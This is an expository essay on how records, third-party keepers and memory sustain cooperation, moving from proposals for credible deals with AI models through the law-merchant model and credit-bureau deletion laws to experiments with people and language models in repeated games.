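A promise is more credible if somebody other than the developer has to keep it. Redwood Research would set up a foundation whose trustees represent the models' interests. The developer would pay money into it for a particular model, and most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The model would mainly have to trust the trustees. A reader's comment on *Being honest with AIs* goes further and proposes neutral arbiters who commit to never developing AI models.

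These arrangements are legally weak because models cannot own property or enforce a contract, and Redwood Research admits that binding trustees to serve a model's interests might be hard. Pan notes that even money in an account the model controls could be seized, and so prefers quick, irreversible payments. These also avoid relying on promises about the distant future, which a single company may have no authority to make.

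It is also unclear who the other party is, because a deal with one copy of a model may not bind the rest, which don't remember agreeing to it. Redwood Research suggests letting the model write a summary of the agreement for developers to add to later prompts, or training the model on documents about the deal. Either way, unless an outsider also keeps a record, the developer controls the only account of the agreement that the other copies will see.

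## Measure the leverage of a third party who keeps the records

A record can sustain a bargain after the parties have forgotten their dealings, but it also gives power to whoever keeps it. The keeper can charge for access, lie about the record's contents, or delete an entry. Milgrom and colleagues, whose study of medieval merchants supplied the trade game, built the standard model, in which the record keeper is a judge who cannot force anyone to do anything.

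### Strangers who know nothing of each other

The analysis begins with a market that has no record keeper, where no two traders meet twice and no chain of partners leads from a trader's victims to anyone that trader will meet later. As in the earlier example of such a market, everyone cheats in every round and gets a payoff of 0, however patient the traders are.

Information alone would solve the problem. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if all traders knew who had broken the rules in the previous round, they could sustain honesty by cheating the offenders, even if no pair ever met again. The condition is

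δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)],

which is 1/2 when α = 2 and β = 1, the same as for two traders who always meet.

Getting the information to the right people is difficult. In a large market, telling everyone about every trade would cost too much. Traders also have little reason to help, since victims don't recover their losses by reporting them, and checking a partner's past mostly protects other people.

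### A judge without force

The judge, whom Milgrom and colleagues call the law merchant, keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Each round has six steps.

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee Q to ask whether its partner has an unpaid judgment. Both traders know who has asked.
2. The two play the trade game.
3. A victim of cheating may appeal to the judge at a cost C, but only if it paid for a query in step 1.
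4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages J to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to the permanent list.

Traders with clean records pay to query the record keeper. If both traders in a match have done so and neither has an unpaid judgment, both trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. Victims appeal, and the cheater pays the damages unless it already has an unpaid judgment.

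Each step has to be in the trader's own interest. Traders pay for queries because anyone who skips one can expect the partner to cheat and cannot appeal. A cheat who refuses to pay damages gets 0 in every later round, while one who pays goes on earning 1 − Q. Let f(J) be the cheat's cost of paying damages of J, which can exceed J because moving wealth over long distances is expensive. The cheat pays if

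f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The payment must also be large enough to deter cheating, so f(J) ≥ α − 1, and the damages must cover the cost of the appeal, so J ≥ C. The judge can choose damages that satisfy all three conditions if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Traders then earn an average of 1 − Q per round. No one cheats, so no one pays for an appeal, but appeals must still be cheap enough to be a believable threat.

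The system can keep trade honest even when the temptation to cheat is strong. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest gain, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. Damages of 6, of which the victim receives 3, still sustain honest trade if δ is at least 0.9.

If queries are free and appeals cost little, the condition reduces to δ ≥ (α − 1)/α, the threshold for two traders using grim trigger. Strangers who can check only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment can therefore discipline each other as effectively as two partners who remember everything. Honest trade would continue even if all the traders' memories were erased, as long as the judge's list survived and traders could look up their own standing.

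### What an honest keeper can charge

Milgrom and colleagues treat Q mainly as the cost of running the system, but a keeper with no competitors could set it to make a profit. When appeals are cheap, the condition for honest trade rearranges to

Q ≤ 1 − (α − 1)(1 − δ)/δ.

With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, the keeper can take about 0.89 of each trader's gain of 1 per round, leaving the trader 0.11. Over all later rounds, that remainder has a present value of 1, which equals the gain from cheating once. If the keeper charged more, traders would have too little to lose by cheating, honest trade would end, and nobody would pay for queries.

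A keeper who loses records must charge less. Suppose each unpaid judgment disappears with probability q after every round. Then δ(1 − q) replaces δ in the condition, as it does when two traders' memories are randomly erased. The table gives the highest fee the keeper can charge when δ = 0.9.

| Temptation α | No records disappear | 10% disappear each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
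| 4 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

A keeper who wants to earn high fees therefore has a reason to protect the list and not to sell deletions cheaply. Suppose Q = 0.5 and α = 2. A clean record is then worth 4.5 to a trader who has just cheated, so demand for deletions would be high. But if a deletion costs less than the damages, the cheat will pay the keeper instead of the victim. Victims will then stop appealing, the keeper will no longer hear about new offences, and traders can cheat without consequences.

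### The threat of a false record

Milgrom and colleagues next let the judge demand a bribe from a trader with a clean record by threatening to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist. The trader can't tell anyone else about the demand. If the judge can back down, then in one equilibrium the trader ignores the threat and the judge doesn't carry it out. A judge who is committed to carrying out the threat is a harder case.

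What protects the trader is the expectation that paying once will lead to further demands. The judge will ask a trader who has paid for α − Q in every later round, which leaves it nothing. Such a trader has no future earnings to protect, so it cheats at once and refuses to pay damages. Even if the first bribe is tiny, paying it therefore brings the trader at most α − Q. Refusing costs it today's trade but preserves 1 − Q in every later round. Refusing is better if

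α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ),

which Milgrom and colleagues write as

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

When this holds, making a threat only loses the judge a fee, so the judge never does it. Resisting extortion takes more patience than honest trade, because the trader has to turn down α − Q rather than α − 1. The table applies both conditions to the three sample markets in the paper.

| Query fee Q | Temptation α | Minimum δ with an honest judge | Minimum δ to resist extortion |
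|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

This is only one equilibrium. The traders might instead expect to pay a bribe every round, and see only a larger demand as the start of endless extortion. The expected bribe then works like a second fee. With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, traders will refuse larger demands as long as the fee and the bribe total at most 0.875.

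That is slightly less than the 0.89 the keeper could charge openly, so in this equilibrium the threat of false records doesn't increase the most the keeper can take. The threat matters when something else limits the official fee. For example, if the local lord capped Q at 0.5, the judge could collect up to another 0.375 in bribes from each trader in every round.

### Erasing the memory of a bribe

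A trader can follow this strategy only if it remembers whether it has paid before. Suppose the judge can also erase that memory without leaving a gap the trader would notice.

A trader that doesn't know about this power is still protected. It still expects one payment to lead to endless extortion, so it refuses the first demand and the judge has no payment to erase. Erasing the refusal and asking again doesn't help the judge, because the trader will refuse the same demand again.

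A trader who knows about the power has no such protection. It can foresee that after the erasure it will treat the next demand as if it had never paid, so paying today won't make it easier to extort tomorrow. If it refuses, it loses today's trade, which is worth 1 − Q, so it will pay any bribe up to that amount, in this round and every later one. The judge also has no reason to ask for less, since the trader will not remember an excessive demand.

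But a trader who expects to hand over all its future gains has no reason to be honest. Its partner can work this out, so both cheat and nobody pays for queries. The judge loses the fees as well as the bribes, and would do better to give up the power to erase records if it could prove it had done so.

The traders can protect themselves in two ways. First, an operator can give a trading agent a fixed rule to refuse every bribe. The rule doesn't depend on whether the agent has paid before, so erasing its memory changes nothing. Second, a trader can keep receipts where the judge cannot reach them. A trader that finds a receipt knows it has paid and can expect more demands, which restores its original reason to refuse. An unexplained gap in its diary would have the same effect.

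### Hiding a real offence

A trader might also bribe the judge to conceal an existing judgment against it. The trader would normally get 0, but if the judgment is hidden, it can pay for a query, cheat an unsuspecting partner and refuse to pay the new damages. This gains it α − Q, part of which it can offer the judge. Milgrom and colleagues suspect that this is the hardest kind of corruption to deter and leave the problem open.

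The victim could respond by boycotting the judge. Suppose α = 2, δ = 0.9, and answering queries costs the judge nothing. The judge could collect up to 2 from the dishonest trader, including the query fee, but would lose future fees worth 9Q if the victim never paid for another query. The judge therefore stays honest if Q is at least 0.22. The victim has grounds for suspicion because, under the agreed strategy, a trader with a clean record would have been honest or at least paid the damages.

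Dixit (2001), in *On Modes of Economic Governance*, studies a related problem, in which a keeper who sells information takes money from one customer to let it cheat another. A simplified version appears in lecture slides by Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*. With the trade game's payoffs and r = (1 − δ)/δ, the fee F must satisfy

r(α − 1) ≤ F ≤ 1 − r(α − 1).

The upper limit equals the law merchant's maximum fee. The lower limit keeps the record keeper honest, because if a customer's future fees are worth too little, the keeper gains more by betraying that customer. With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, the fee must be between 0.11 and 0.89. The minimum is lower than 0.22 because a customer with a clean record could have traded honestly anyway, so it values permission to cheat less than a known cheat values concealment.

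When α = 2, the two limits are compatible only if δ is at least 2/3. If the judge were always honest and charged no fee, δ would have to be only 1/2, so the need to keep the judge honest makes cooperation harder to sustain.

The problem gets worse if some people in the market always cheat. A victim then cannot tell whether the keeper betrayed it or its partner was one of these cheats. In Dixit's solution, a customer whose partner cheats has some probability of leaving the keeper, whatever the real cause. Honest keepers therefore sometimes lose customers, but if cheated customers never left, a keeper could betray them without losing their business.

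### Keepers who run a business

Dixit takes an example from the sociologist Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a man called Peppe to oversee the deal. Peppe took 2% when he only supplied information and more when he also guaranteed the deal.

A keeper like Peppe has to deal with people who benefit from the record without paying for it. If he recorded every offence, traders would be honest with everyone, and nobody would need to be his customer. Dixit's keeper therefore records only offences against customers. The service is more valuable because traders can cheat anyone who hasn't paid without it going on their record.

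This keeper can also extort a second fee by threatening to label an honest customer a cheat. In Dixit's model, the customer responds by never coming back. Losing the customer's future fees deters the keeper if the discount factor, which also includes the chances that both stay in business, is high enough. It must be above 1/2 if running the service costs almost nothing, and at least 2/3 if costs take up half the fee.

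Customers therefore have most to fear from a keeper who may soon lose the position. Dixit points out that the most profitable markets attract the fiercest competition for that position, which shortens the time each keeper can expect to hold it. As a result, it may be impossible to sustain a trustworthy private keeper in the markets where one would do the most good.

A keeper who punishes cheats directly can charge even more. Suppose two traders who both cheat get 0.2 instead of 0, with α = 2 and δ = 0.9 as before. The formulas in Dixit's slides let a seller of information charge at most 0.69 and an enforcer charge 1, although honest trade raises each trader's payoff by only 0.8. A trader who doesn't pay the enforcer would be punished for cheating the enforcer's customers, so its best option is to leave the market and get 0. Before the enforcer arrived, it could have had at least 0.2. The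 traders as a group would be better off without the enforcer, but no single trader can regain the 0.2 by refusing to pay.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studies a certifier who learns the quality of sellers' goods and chooses what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and can still collect a large share of the surplus in fees.

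For example, suppose the quality of a good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth, and they assume that goods without a certificate are worthless. Even if the certifier gives a certificate to anybody who pays, buyers will pay 0.5 for a certified good, because that is the average quality. Every seller will therefore pay up to 0.5 for a certificate, and the certifier takes all of it. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

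### What the leverage depends on

A keeper's leverage depends on four conditions.

- **Sole control.** Traders must have nowhere else to get the information. A second keeper doesn't necessarily change this, because its list may be incomplete. Milgrom and colleagues note that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and then return to the Champagne fairs in good standing. Competing keepers can solve this by sharing their lists, but Dixit warns that the contact may lead them to collude.
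- **Reports that nobody can check.** A false record is frightening only if others will believe it. If every judgment needed the victim's signature, for example, an accused trader could ask to see it.
- **Credible threats.** The keeper must be willing to carry out a threat even though doing so costs it a fee.
- **No rival record.** The traders must have no evidence of their own, such as receipts or tokens. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, compares the judge with blockchains, public ledgers that let anyone look up past transactions. Such a ledger contains far more than traders need, and it may be a poor fit when they disagree about what counts as cheating.

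An honest keeper can charge a high fee if agents cannot get the information elsewhere, even if they can all check its reports. Extortion also requires the second and third conditions.

### Doubts about the medieval case

The Champagne fairs partly resembled the model. The authorities admitted only merchants in good standing, so merchants could trust that anyone inside had a good record. But the authorities also jailed cheats, which the judge in the model cannot do. Milgrom and colleagues call the model a stylisation and admit that it doesn't fully explain trade beyond a single centre.

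Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, repeat the economist Oliver Williamson's criticism that the model leaves out which real transactions met its conditions and why the system broke down. Almendares mentions that some researchers go further and doubt that the law merchant existed as a legal code. Angelucci and Meraglia (2013), in *Trade, Self-Governance, and the Provision of Law and Order*, conclude from historical research that merchant law relied on local officials. If so, officials could enforce the judges' rulings, and the model probably understates the judges' leverage.

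Officials in England between 1066 and 1307 used such leverage. Angelucci and Meraglia describe how easily these officials used the courts for extortion. Many owed the king a fixed sum and could keep anything they collected beyond it. People became reluctant to use the courts, much as the traders in the model stop paying for queries when the judge takes too much.

Many towns responded by buying the right to appoint their own officials. By 1307, the king had granted this right to 53 of about 145 boroughs under direct royal control. Lincoln agreed to pay £180 a year, £40 more than the royal sheriffs had been handing over. Similarly, in Dixit's model, a group that hires its own keeper can pay the minimum fee instead of the maximum (0.11 instead of 0.89 in the example above). The prices towns paid suggest that extortion had been costing them a lot, although the king's need for money for wars also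 helps explain why he sold these rights.

State courts eventually replaced the private judges. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that this saved money, because a state that can seize a cheat's property doesn't need every trader to pay for a query before every deal. Masten and Prüfer show that when courts offer protection, some people will deal with a known cheat whom they would otherwise have refused. A bad record then does a trader less harm, which weakens both the deterrent against cheating and a keeper's threat to falsify records.

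### Laws that delete records

The state can also limit a keeper's power by ordering it to delete old entries. Honest trade can survive this. Suppose each unpaid judgment in the law merchant model expires after a fixed number of rounds. With α = 2, δ = 0.9 and a fee of 0.5, three rounds is long enough to deter cheating. With a fee of 0.8, traders lose less by being shut out of the market, so the record must last eight rounds. A limit of ten rounds would lower the highest possible fee only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.83.

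Expiry dates do less damage than wiping everyone's memory on a common schedule. Each record lasts for a fixed time after the offence, so the traders never reach a round in which they all know that cheating will go unpunished.

Most countries impose limits like these on credit bureaus, which keep records of borrowers' debts and defaults. Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, write that of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in January 2007, more than 90% restricted how long the bureaus could report negative information. American bureaus may report a bankruptcy for up to ten years and most other negative information for up to seven.

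Elul and Gottardi cite research by David Musto on Americans whose bankruptcies had been deleted from their credit files. Among those with few other problems on record, credit scores rose by 19% and credit card limits by $1,800. These borrowers were also more likely to default on new loans than others with similar scores, so the deleted information had been useful to lenders.

Elul and Gottardi nevertheless find that deletion can make the economy as a whole better off. In their model, entrepreneurs need a new loan for every project. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed, while risky ones sometimes fail, though less often if they make an effort. A default therefore proves that the borrower is risky, and nobody will lend to them again.

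Deleting records of defaults reduces the penalty for failing, which weakens borrowers' incentive to make an effort in the first place. But it also lets a borrower who has already failed borrow again. Lenders can no longer distinguish this borrower from the safe ones, so they charge a lower interest rate, which makes success more rewarding. The borrower also regains a good reputation, which another default could destroy.

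The second effect is larger when effort is a small burden on borrowers and there are not too many risky borrowers. In one example, a successful project returns three times the loan, and effort raises a risky borrower's chance of success from 33% to 43%. If 5% of new borrowers are safe, the best policy is to delete about 64% of defaults. Deleting all of them is best only under much stricter conditions.

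Lenders would never choose to ignore this information, because each loses money by lending to someone it knows to be risky. Elul and Gottardi conclude that only regulation can bring about the deletion. They find support in a study of Sweden, which shortened how long bureaus could report defaults. Lenders became stricter with borrowers who had poor records, and default rates rose, but total lending increased. The American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015) adds that Swedish research suggests deleting defaults after only a couple of years could be best, but that the right period for the United States is still unknown.

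In other markets, good records may be the ones that should disappear first. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2018) studies sellers whose quality changes over time. Suppose a good product is worth 3 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and selling either costs the seller 1. If 30% of sellers are good at any time, an average product is worth only 0.9, less than the cost of selling it, so buyers won't deal with sellers they know nothing about.

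Permanent records eventually destroy this market. Every good seller turns bad at some point, and a dissatisfied customer reports it. The seller may later become good again, but the chance of this never rises above 30%, so the expected value of its product stays below 0.9. Nobody buys from it again, so it cannot earn a better record. One by one, all the sellers drop out.

Deleting bad records late and good ones early can keep a market from shutting down. It keeps many bad sellers out of the group with no record and returns good sellers to it, which raises the group's average quality until buyers are willing to try its members. Their purchases then produce new information. Bad records should still expire eventually, because a seller's quality may have changed and society gains from finding out. No single buyer will take the risk of buying from a seller with a bad record, since most of the benefit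 goes to later buyers.

Elul and Gottardi recommend almost the opposite, deleting failures and keeping successes. In their model, borrowers never change type, and deletion helps by giving those who have failed a reason to try again. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, sellers can't control their quality, so incentives don't matter, and deletion helps by persuading buyers to take a chance on sellers with no record. Whether a law should delete good or bad records first therefore depends on whether the main problem in the market is motivating people or learning about them.

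## Test the predictions on people and on language models

Game theorists can work out which bargains could survive an erasure, but we need experiments to find out which ones people and AI agents reach.

### Isolating the effect of memory

A fair test changes how much of the past players can see and keeps everything else the same, including the payoffs, the chance of another round and what players know about each other's memory. If an experimenter removes the history by ending one relationship and starting another, the players also lose any future rounds with their old partner, and the experimenter cannot separate the two effects.

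A language model agent's memory of earlier rounds is usually text in its prompt, the material the model receives before it answers. Cutting the history from 80 rounds to two also makes the prompt much shorter, and length alone can change how a model answers. The experimenter can control for this by replacing the deleted rounds with neutral text or invented rounds.

People cannot forget on request. Experimenters therefore usually keep them from recognising their partners, which removes only part of what a real erasure would.

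| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players keep the same partner | Payoffs, chance of another round | The effect of forgetting, because players still remember their own past rounds |
| How many past rounds a model sees | Payoffs, chance of another round | Whether the length of the text or its content matters |
| What the visible rounds contain | Payoffs, chance of another round, length of the text | The effect of deleting rounds, because invented rounds are also evidence about the partner |
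| Whether agents carry over scores of each other's conduct | Payoffs, number of meetings | Whether agents fail because the scores are wrong or because they don't use them |

Low cooperation does not refute the folk theorem, because mutual cheating is an equilibrium at any discount factor δ. But cooperation among players who remember nothing would count against the theory.

### Partners and strangers

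Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the trade game with α = 2 and β = 1. After each round, the game continued with probability δ = 0.9. Some students kept the same partner throughout a game, while others played a random member of their group of 6 or 14 in each round.

Players in fixed pairs and players matched with strangers behaved similarly at first. With experience, cooperation became the norm in fixed pairs, where the threshold for δ is only 1/2. Among strangers, cheating quickly became the norm, although some students were willing to cooperate if others did and a few tried to coax their groups back to cooperation. When Duffy and Ochs moved a group from fixed pairs to random matching, its cooperation broke down immediately. Moving a group from random matching to fixed pairs ended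 a norm of cheating just as easily, so the difference came from the matching rather than the people.

Contagion, in which victims cheat whomever they meet next, could in theory have sustained full cooperation in groups of either size. Everyone also saw the random number, so the students could have used it to signal an amnesty. Neither smaller groups nor information about an opponent's past payoffs or actions made much difference. With these exact values of α, β and δ, knowing a partner's last move is in theory enough to sustain cooperation, but only under the randomised rule described earlier, which the students were unlikely to find by themselves.

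Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found that cooperation was high even when participants knew nothing about their partner's past, and that it rose with experience. They placed 160 participants in anonymous groups of four, with a 95% chance of another round and payoffs equivalent to α = 4/3 and β = 1/3.

Contagion is easier to sustain with these numbers. By the formula for a market of four traders, it deters anyone from cheating first if δ is at least 0.44. Victims also have a reason to cheat in turn, because if only the victim and the first cheat have started cheating, the victim loses 0.33 on average by staying honest for one more round and gains only 0.28 later. But the experiment had smaller groups, a weaker temptation to cheat and a longer expected future than Duffy and Ochs's, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered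 most.

Camera and Casari also varied what participants could see and do. Cooperation was high when participants could see who their opponents were and what each had done before. Seeing every past action in the group without names did not raise cooperation. Letting participants give up 5 points to take 10 from an opponent raised it significantly.

They attribute these results to how people prefer to punish. The average participant cheated opponents who had personally cheated them, avoided punishing people indiscriminately, and paid little attention to what an opponent had done to others. Names therefore seem to help mainly by letting victims find the person who cheated them. If so, a party that forgets who cheated it loses most of the information it would have used, even if it remembers being cheated.

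This also counts against contagion as a description of real behaviour, because contagion requires victims to cheat innocent people. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, found that grim trigger describes individual play poorly and that people use many different strategies.

### Tokens against numerical records

In theory, a good enough record can sustain any exchange that money can. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) tested whether people use records and money in the same way in *Money is more than memory*. They put 456 participants in groups of eight, where each person alternated between being able to help and needing help. Partners were anonymous and changed at random. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 6 points and raised the other person's from 4 to 20. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from round 20 on it continued with probability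 0.75 after each round.

Giving up 6 points now to gain 16 in the next round is worthwhile if 16δ ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 0.375. People could therefore sustain full cooperation without tokens or records, especially because everyone learned after each round whether all four pairs had behaved alike.

Some groups also had four tokens, which people could exchange for help. In other groups, the computer kept a balance for each person, adding 1 when they gave help and subtracting 1 when they received it. Participants could see only whether their partner's balance was above zero. Both systems allowed the same efficient rule: people with no tokens or a zero balance help anyone who has tokens or a positive balance.

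The table gives the share of meetings in which people helped during the last of five games. Experienced players had taken part in an earlier session of the same kind.

| What the group had | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 29% |
| Numerical records | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |
| Tokens and records | 62% | 86% |

Bigoni and her co-authors attribute the advantage of tokens to their scarcity. A person who refuses to help earns no token and so cannot buy help in the next round. Helping someone who has no token earns nothing, so people have little reason to do it. With numerical records, helping anyone raises the helper's balance, even if the recipient's is far below zero. Helpers built up large balances while free riders ran up debts. The people who helped least earned the most with records and the least with tokens.

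To test this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues let people in other groups create a token whenever they ran out. Cooperation then fell below its level with numerical records. They also estimated that 22% of participants would usually help someone with an empty balance when tokens were scarce, compared with 33% when tokens were unlimited and 45% with records.

Free riding becomes more attractive when some people help regardless of the other person's balance. If a share p of people do this, the threshold in the model rises from 0.375 to 0.375/(1 − p), which is 0.48 with scarce tokens and 0.68 with records. The 0.68 threshold is close to the actual 0.75.

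Familiarity with money probably doesn't explain the result. The instructions called the tokens "tickets" and never mentioned trade, and in the first game, groups with tokens cooperated less than groups with nothing. People learned to use the tokens as money during the session. When they had both tokens and records, they largely ignored the records.

The experiment doesn't contradict Kocherlakota's theorem, which concerns what full histories make possible. People saw only whether a balance was positive, which is a much poorer record and doesn't show whether somebody refused to help in order to punish a free rider. The experiment also didn't test whether tokens help people who forget, because everyone could see their own past decisions on the screen.

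### Language models with longer histories

An experimenter can control exactly what a language model remembers. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models whose weights anyone can download play against copies of themselves. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.99, up to 500 rounds, and the agents knew this probability. Depending on the run, they saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The prompt told them to aim for long-term rewards and to reason in writing before choosing. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times.

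They used four games. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game resemble the ones described earlier. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a fund that grows by half and is shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and both receive the lower one. The player who named the lower price also gets a bonus, which is taken from the other player.

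The table gives cooperation rates for some of the combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26% | 98% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
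| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

Agents with no memory should never cooperate, however likely another round is. Cooperation rates in the trust game were close to this, at 0.2% to 14.5%, but in the prisoner's dilemma five models cooperated between 36% and 54% of the time, and Mistral-7B 82% of the time. When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning, four of the seven models cooperated in every round, still with no memory. Models that remember nothing cannot be reciprocating, so they must cooperate for some other reason, perhaps because of how people discuss the game in their training text.

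Remembering one round raised every model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to at least 99%. This fits the theory, in which two players who both remember the last round can sustain honesty as well as players who remember everything. But Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good when it remembered one round, and contributed 74% of the time when it remembered two.

Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. When the number of remembered rounds rose from 2 to 80, cooperation fell by more than half in 11 combinations, including a fall from 92.1% to 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma. The 18 also include Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell by only three percentage points. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90%.

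The theory doesn't predict this decline. Players who can cooperate with a memory of one round could do the same with 80 by ignoring the other 79. But the theory allows for a decline if players make mistakes and refuse to forgive them. Suppose each of two players cheats by accident 1% of the time, and both then cheat for as long as they can remember the accident. An accident ends cooperation about once every 50 rounds, so they cooperate 96% of the time (50/52) if they remember two rounds and 38% of the time (50/130) if they remember 80.

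Liu and colleagues describe a similar process in which one defection provokes another and the record of both stays in the prompt for many rounds. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation had already fallen to 23% with ten remembered rounds, whereas the same calculation gives 83%. This model either made many more mistakes than the calculation assumes or reacted to them much more harshly.

### What in the history does the damage

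To separate the effect of a history's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced up to 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, though less when more real rounds were left in place. Since the amount of text didn't change, the recovery came from its content.

The agents also saw a long record of a trustworthy partner, so the test doesn't show what deleting the bad rounds would do. It is closer to a keeper falsifying a record than erasing it.

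A second test gave agents unequal memories, as when only one party to a bargain forgets. In the trust game, pairs cooperated less when one agent remembered 2 rounds and the other remembered 80 than when both remembered 2. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory contributed more often than its two partners with long memories, by 33 percentage points.

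The agent with the short memory could still respond to the last two rounds, so its partner had less reason to cheat than the partner of a trader who forgets everything. Old grievances are a more likely cause.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 remembered rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that models use the reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

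That comparison uses the game where reasoning hurt Llama most, and the effect does not hold for every model. In the trust game, full cooperation yields a payoff of 10 and no cooperation yields 4. GPT-OSS-120B's average payoff fell from 9.9 to 4.4 as its history grew, even without reasoning. Gemma-3-12B earned more when it reasoned.

Liu and colleagues also counted words in 378,000 reasoning traces. As histories grew longer, models wrote less about long-term benefits and mutual gain, while language about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. To test whether thinking about the future helps maintain cooperation, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game that focused heavily on the long term. The table compares how much the model cooperated before and after this training when it remembered 80 rounds.

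| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The improvement extended to three games that were not in the training data. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, without looking at the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to weigh the future or simply to cooperate, and either would produce these figures when it plays against copies of itself. Testing it against a partner that cheats repeatedly would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that understands repeated games should eventually stop cooperating with that partner.

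### Repetition against other arrangements

Repetition and records depend on memory, but other arrangements can sustain cooperation within a single encounter. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of arrangement using the same four games. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played in every combination.

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
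- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round and see their new partner's recent encounters. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of the people that partner met.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a third party choose for them. Its plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Agents agree to pay each other depending on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone cheats and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows these averages after 1,000 steps in which models with higher payoffs became more common and the others rarer.

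| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always cheated. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. These results fit the theory better than the zero-memory results for the open models do, though only the open models' agents expected further rounds.

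Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that another round is likely enough in the arrangements that depend on one. Their prisoner's dilemma again has α = 2 and β = 1, so repetition requires a δ of only 1/2. The large differences between arrangements therefore come from how the models behave. With repetition, payoffs were 77% of the way to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the public goods game, where a single free rider can lower the payoffs of two others.

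Models handled reputation worst, as people did in Duffy and Ochs's random groups. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. They cheated 80% to 100% of the time when their partner had just cheated, which makes sense as punishment but does not reward good conduct.

The fuller record did slightly worse, although in theory it should have helped. The difference is small compared with the variation between games. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with a shorter history and, contrary to the theory, with a lower chance of another round. Neither change made much difference to repetition, but these tests covered only two to four remembered rounds, too few to show the decline that Liu and colleagues found.

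Mediation and contracts are useful for agents with unreliable memories because wiping the agents' history would affect neither. The agents still have to understand the terms for as long as the terms apply, and somebody has to enforce them. Weaker models often failed to delegate to a good mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better in the mixed population.

### When only trust scores survive

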